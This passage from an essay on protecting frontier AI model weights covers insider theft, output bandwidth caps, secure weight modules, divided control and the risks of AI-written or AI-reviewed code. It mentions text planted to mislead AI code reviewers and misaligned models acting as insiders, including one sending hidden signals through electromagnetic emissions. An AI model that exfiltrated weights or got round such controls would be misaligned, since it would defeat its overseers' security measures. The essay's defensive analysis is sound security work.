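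An insider could most plausibly justify raising the cap by citing growth, since a service that gains customers needs more capacity and a request for a faster connection looks like a sign of success. A company could require the security team to approve any increase and recalculate how long a theft would take. It could also have someone outside the infrastructure department measure the actual data flow, in case an installer fits a faster cable than the paperwork specifies.

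A thief could also use large authorised transfers. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires anything too big for the capped connection to leave on encrypted physical media. RAND allows a research network at SL5 to export up to 50 GB a month this way. At that rate, a thief could take the 0.5 TB copy in ten months, faster than under the 5% cap. To prevent this, RAND relies on several people reviewing each export, and on storage devices that hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights. For the 2 TB model, that is 20 GB each, so the thief would have to get 25 full devices past the reviewers.

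### Hardware that cannot release the weights

An enclave runs any code its policy allows, including code that exports the weights. The device RAND proposed for SL5 could not export them, even if a thief had bribed every code signer in the company.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) develop this idea as a "secure weight module". The agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders in AI, security and government, who ranked the module eighth among the most important areas for work. Several of its authors work at Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs.

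The module would have no operating system and would carry out only the operations needed to run a model. One area of memory would store the weights and could be written only once. Another would hold questions, answers and intermediate results. Fixed connections between the two would let the chip calculate with the weights without copying them into the part that communicates with the outside. A separate monitor would stop the device if it did anything unexpected. Because the module would be much simpler than a general-purpose GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it could not export the weights.

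Like RAND's device, the module would take away code signers' power to release the weights, but the company would still have to trust the chip's designers and anyone who handled the weights before they went in. Gekker and colleagues also want the company to be able to update the module's built-in software and change its keys. They insist that the hardware protect the weights whatever software it runs, because otherwise the people who sign updates would gain the power taken from the code signers.

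The model's answers would also still leave the module, so an insider with generous access could collect many of them and train another model to imitate the original. Cryptographers have spent decades working out which operations are safe for a device that protects cryptographic keys. Gekker and colleagues say there is no comparable research for running AI models, so nobody yet knows how to limit what the answers reveal without making the model less useful.

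The module also doesn't exist yet. Gekker and colleagues say the complete device is probably several years from production, and cite estimates from leading firms that protection against physical attacks by states would take between 18 months and four years to develop. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a broader design in which one-way links and strict partitions protect a whole SL5 facility, but this hasn't been built either.

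Companies can already use two-person approval, separate teams, split keys and review delays. They can also use GPU enclaves, though these lack strong physical protection. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it required two people to authorise access to weights and had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. It did not say how strict those limits were. Because an enclave does whatever its controllers authorise, companies for now have to combine enclaves with rules that prevent any controller from acting alone.

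### When AI writes the code

Those rules assume that people write the code and other people review it, but AI now writes much of the code at leading developers. About half of Google's new code was AI-generated by early 2026, according to Gekker and colleagues.

If AI wrote more of the enclave code, there would be fewer human authors to recruit, and the people who approve the AI's work would become more important. Those approvers might also be easier to get past. Gekker and colleagues warn that people who have to approve a growing number of actions they did not initiate will tire and start approving them without proper review. An engineer who wanted to plant a flaw could ask the AI for code that contained it, then blame the AI if somebody noticed.

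Handing the review to a second AI would relieve the human approvers, but Gekker and colleagues think it gives weaker protection than a second person. Two-person approval works because reviewers know different things and make different mistakes. Two AI systems trained on similar data tend to share blind spots, and the same malicious input may fool both, so two copies of one model should probably count as a single reviewer.

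An outsider might also influence an AI reviewer without recruiting anybody. Thiergart and colleagues point out that code from outside the company can contain text written to mislead the AI reviewing it, and that nobody can yet detect such attacks reliably. High pay and careful background checks, which might protect a human reviewer from bribery, don't prevent these attacks.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, define a human insider as someone who abuses an organisation's trust in ways that could do harm, and suggest that the definition also covers AI systems if "person" is replaced with "entity". They caution that known cases of apparent deceit by AI systems can often be explained without assuming intent. A company can decide what access to give a model without settling whether it intends to deceive, because a leak does the same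 damage whatever caused it.

The SL5 draft counts misaligned or compromised models as a distinct insider threat, but for now it relies on defences designed against state attackers. Thiergart and colleagues say these overlap substantially with the defences needed against models. AI models may write and run experiments without full human review of the code, but only in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the enclaves that hold the weights. Those enclaves accept only tested and signed code. The output cap also applies whether a person or a model tries to send the weights out. The draft includes shielded equipment racks, partly because an advanced model might be able to send hidden signals by varying a machine's electromagnetic emissions.

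Enclave code is a small part of what a company writes, so its approvers need not have as much to review as other engineers. If the program changes only a few times a year, two engineers can read every line, whether a person or an AI wrote it. An AI reviewer could still help by finding flaws that both engineers miss. But if the engineers see that the AI has found nothing, they may read less carefully, which is the danger Sagan described. They could avoid this by recording their own conclusions before looking at the AI's.

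Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program cannot do certain things, could reduce the burden on reviewers further. Gekker and colleagues recommend it, along with human review and limits built into hardware, as a more independent check than review by another AI. The engineers would then have to write a specification of what the proof must rule out, covering every way the weights or the key could get out. A corrupt engineer might omit one, so the specification needs two-person approval as well.

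### What divided control costs

The most obvious drawback is slower repairs. A 24-hour delay fits easily within the seven days that RAND allows at SL3 for installing critical security updates on servers, but it is a long time if someone is already exploiting the flaw. The company could immediately withdraw approval from the vulnerable version, which would stop the key management system from releasing the key to it. The company would also have to shut down enclaves that already held the key, and customers might lose the service until the new version was ready.

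Stopping the service needs fewer safeguards than changing the code, because it doesn't expose the weights. A company could let any one controller stop the service but require two people and a day's delay to deploy new code. A disgruntled controller could then cause an expensive interruption, but the company can recover from it. RAND's SL5 rules also put security ahead of availability, and forbid exceptions even when a service is down.

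Losing access permanently is a bigger danger. Suppose that each of five people has a 2% chance of losing their part of a key in a given year, before the company can replace it. If the company needs all five parts, it has a 9.6% chance of locking itself out. If it needs four, the chance is about 0.4%, and if it needs only two, the chance is less than one in a million. Requiring more people makes a conspiracy harder but a lockout more likely. Requiring all five also lets any one of them hold the company to ransom by refusing to cooperate.

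The damage from a lockout depends on which key the company has lost. Without the key that signs new code, existing servers could keep working for a while, but the company could not repair them. If it lost the only key to the only copy of the weights, it would have to train the model again. Keeping several protected copies under separate keys reduces that danger but gives the company more copies to guard. An unencrypted backup in a safe would be a cheaper solution, but anyone who could open the safe could steal the model.

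Companies will also want a way to skip the delay in an emergency. Using it should require at least as many people as the normal procedure and alert someone outside the group. The permission it grants should expire automatically, so that it cannot linger as Ronin's temporary permission did. If one manager can declare an emergency and approve the release, that manager is worth recruiting, even if the company divides control carefully the rest of the time.
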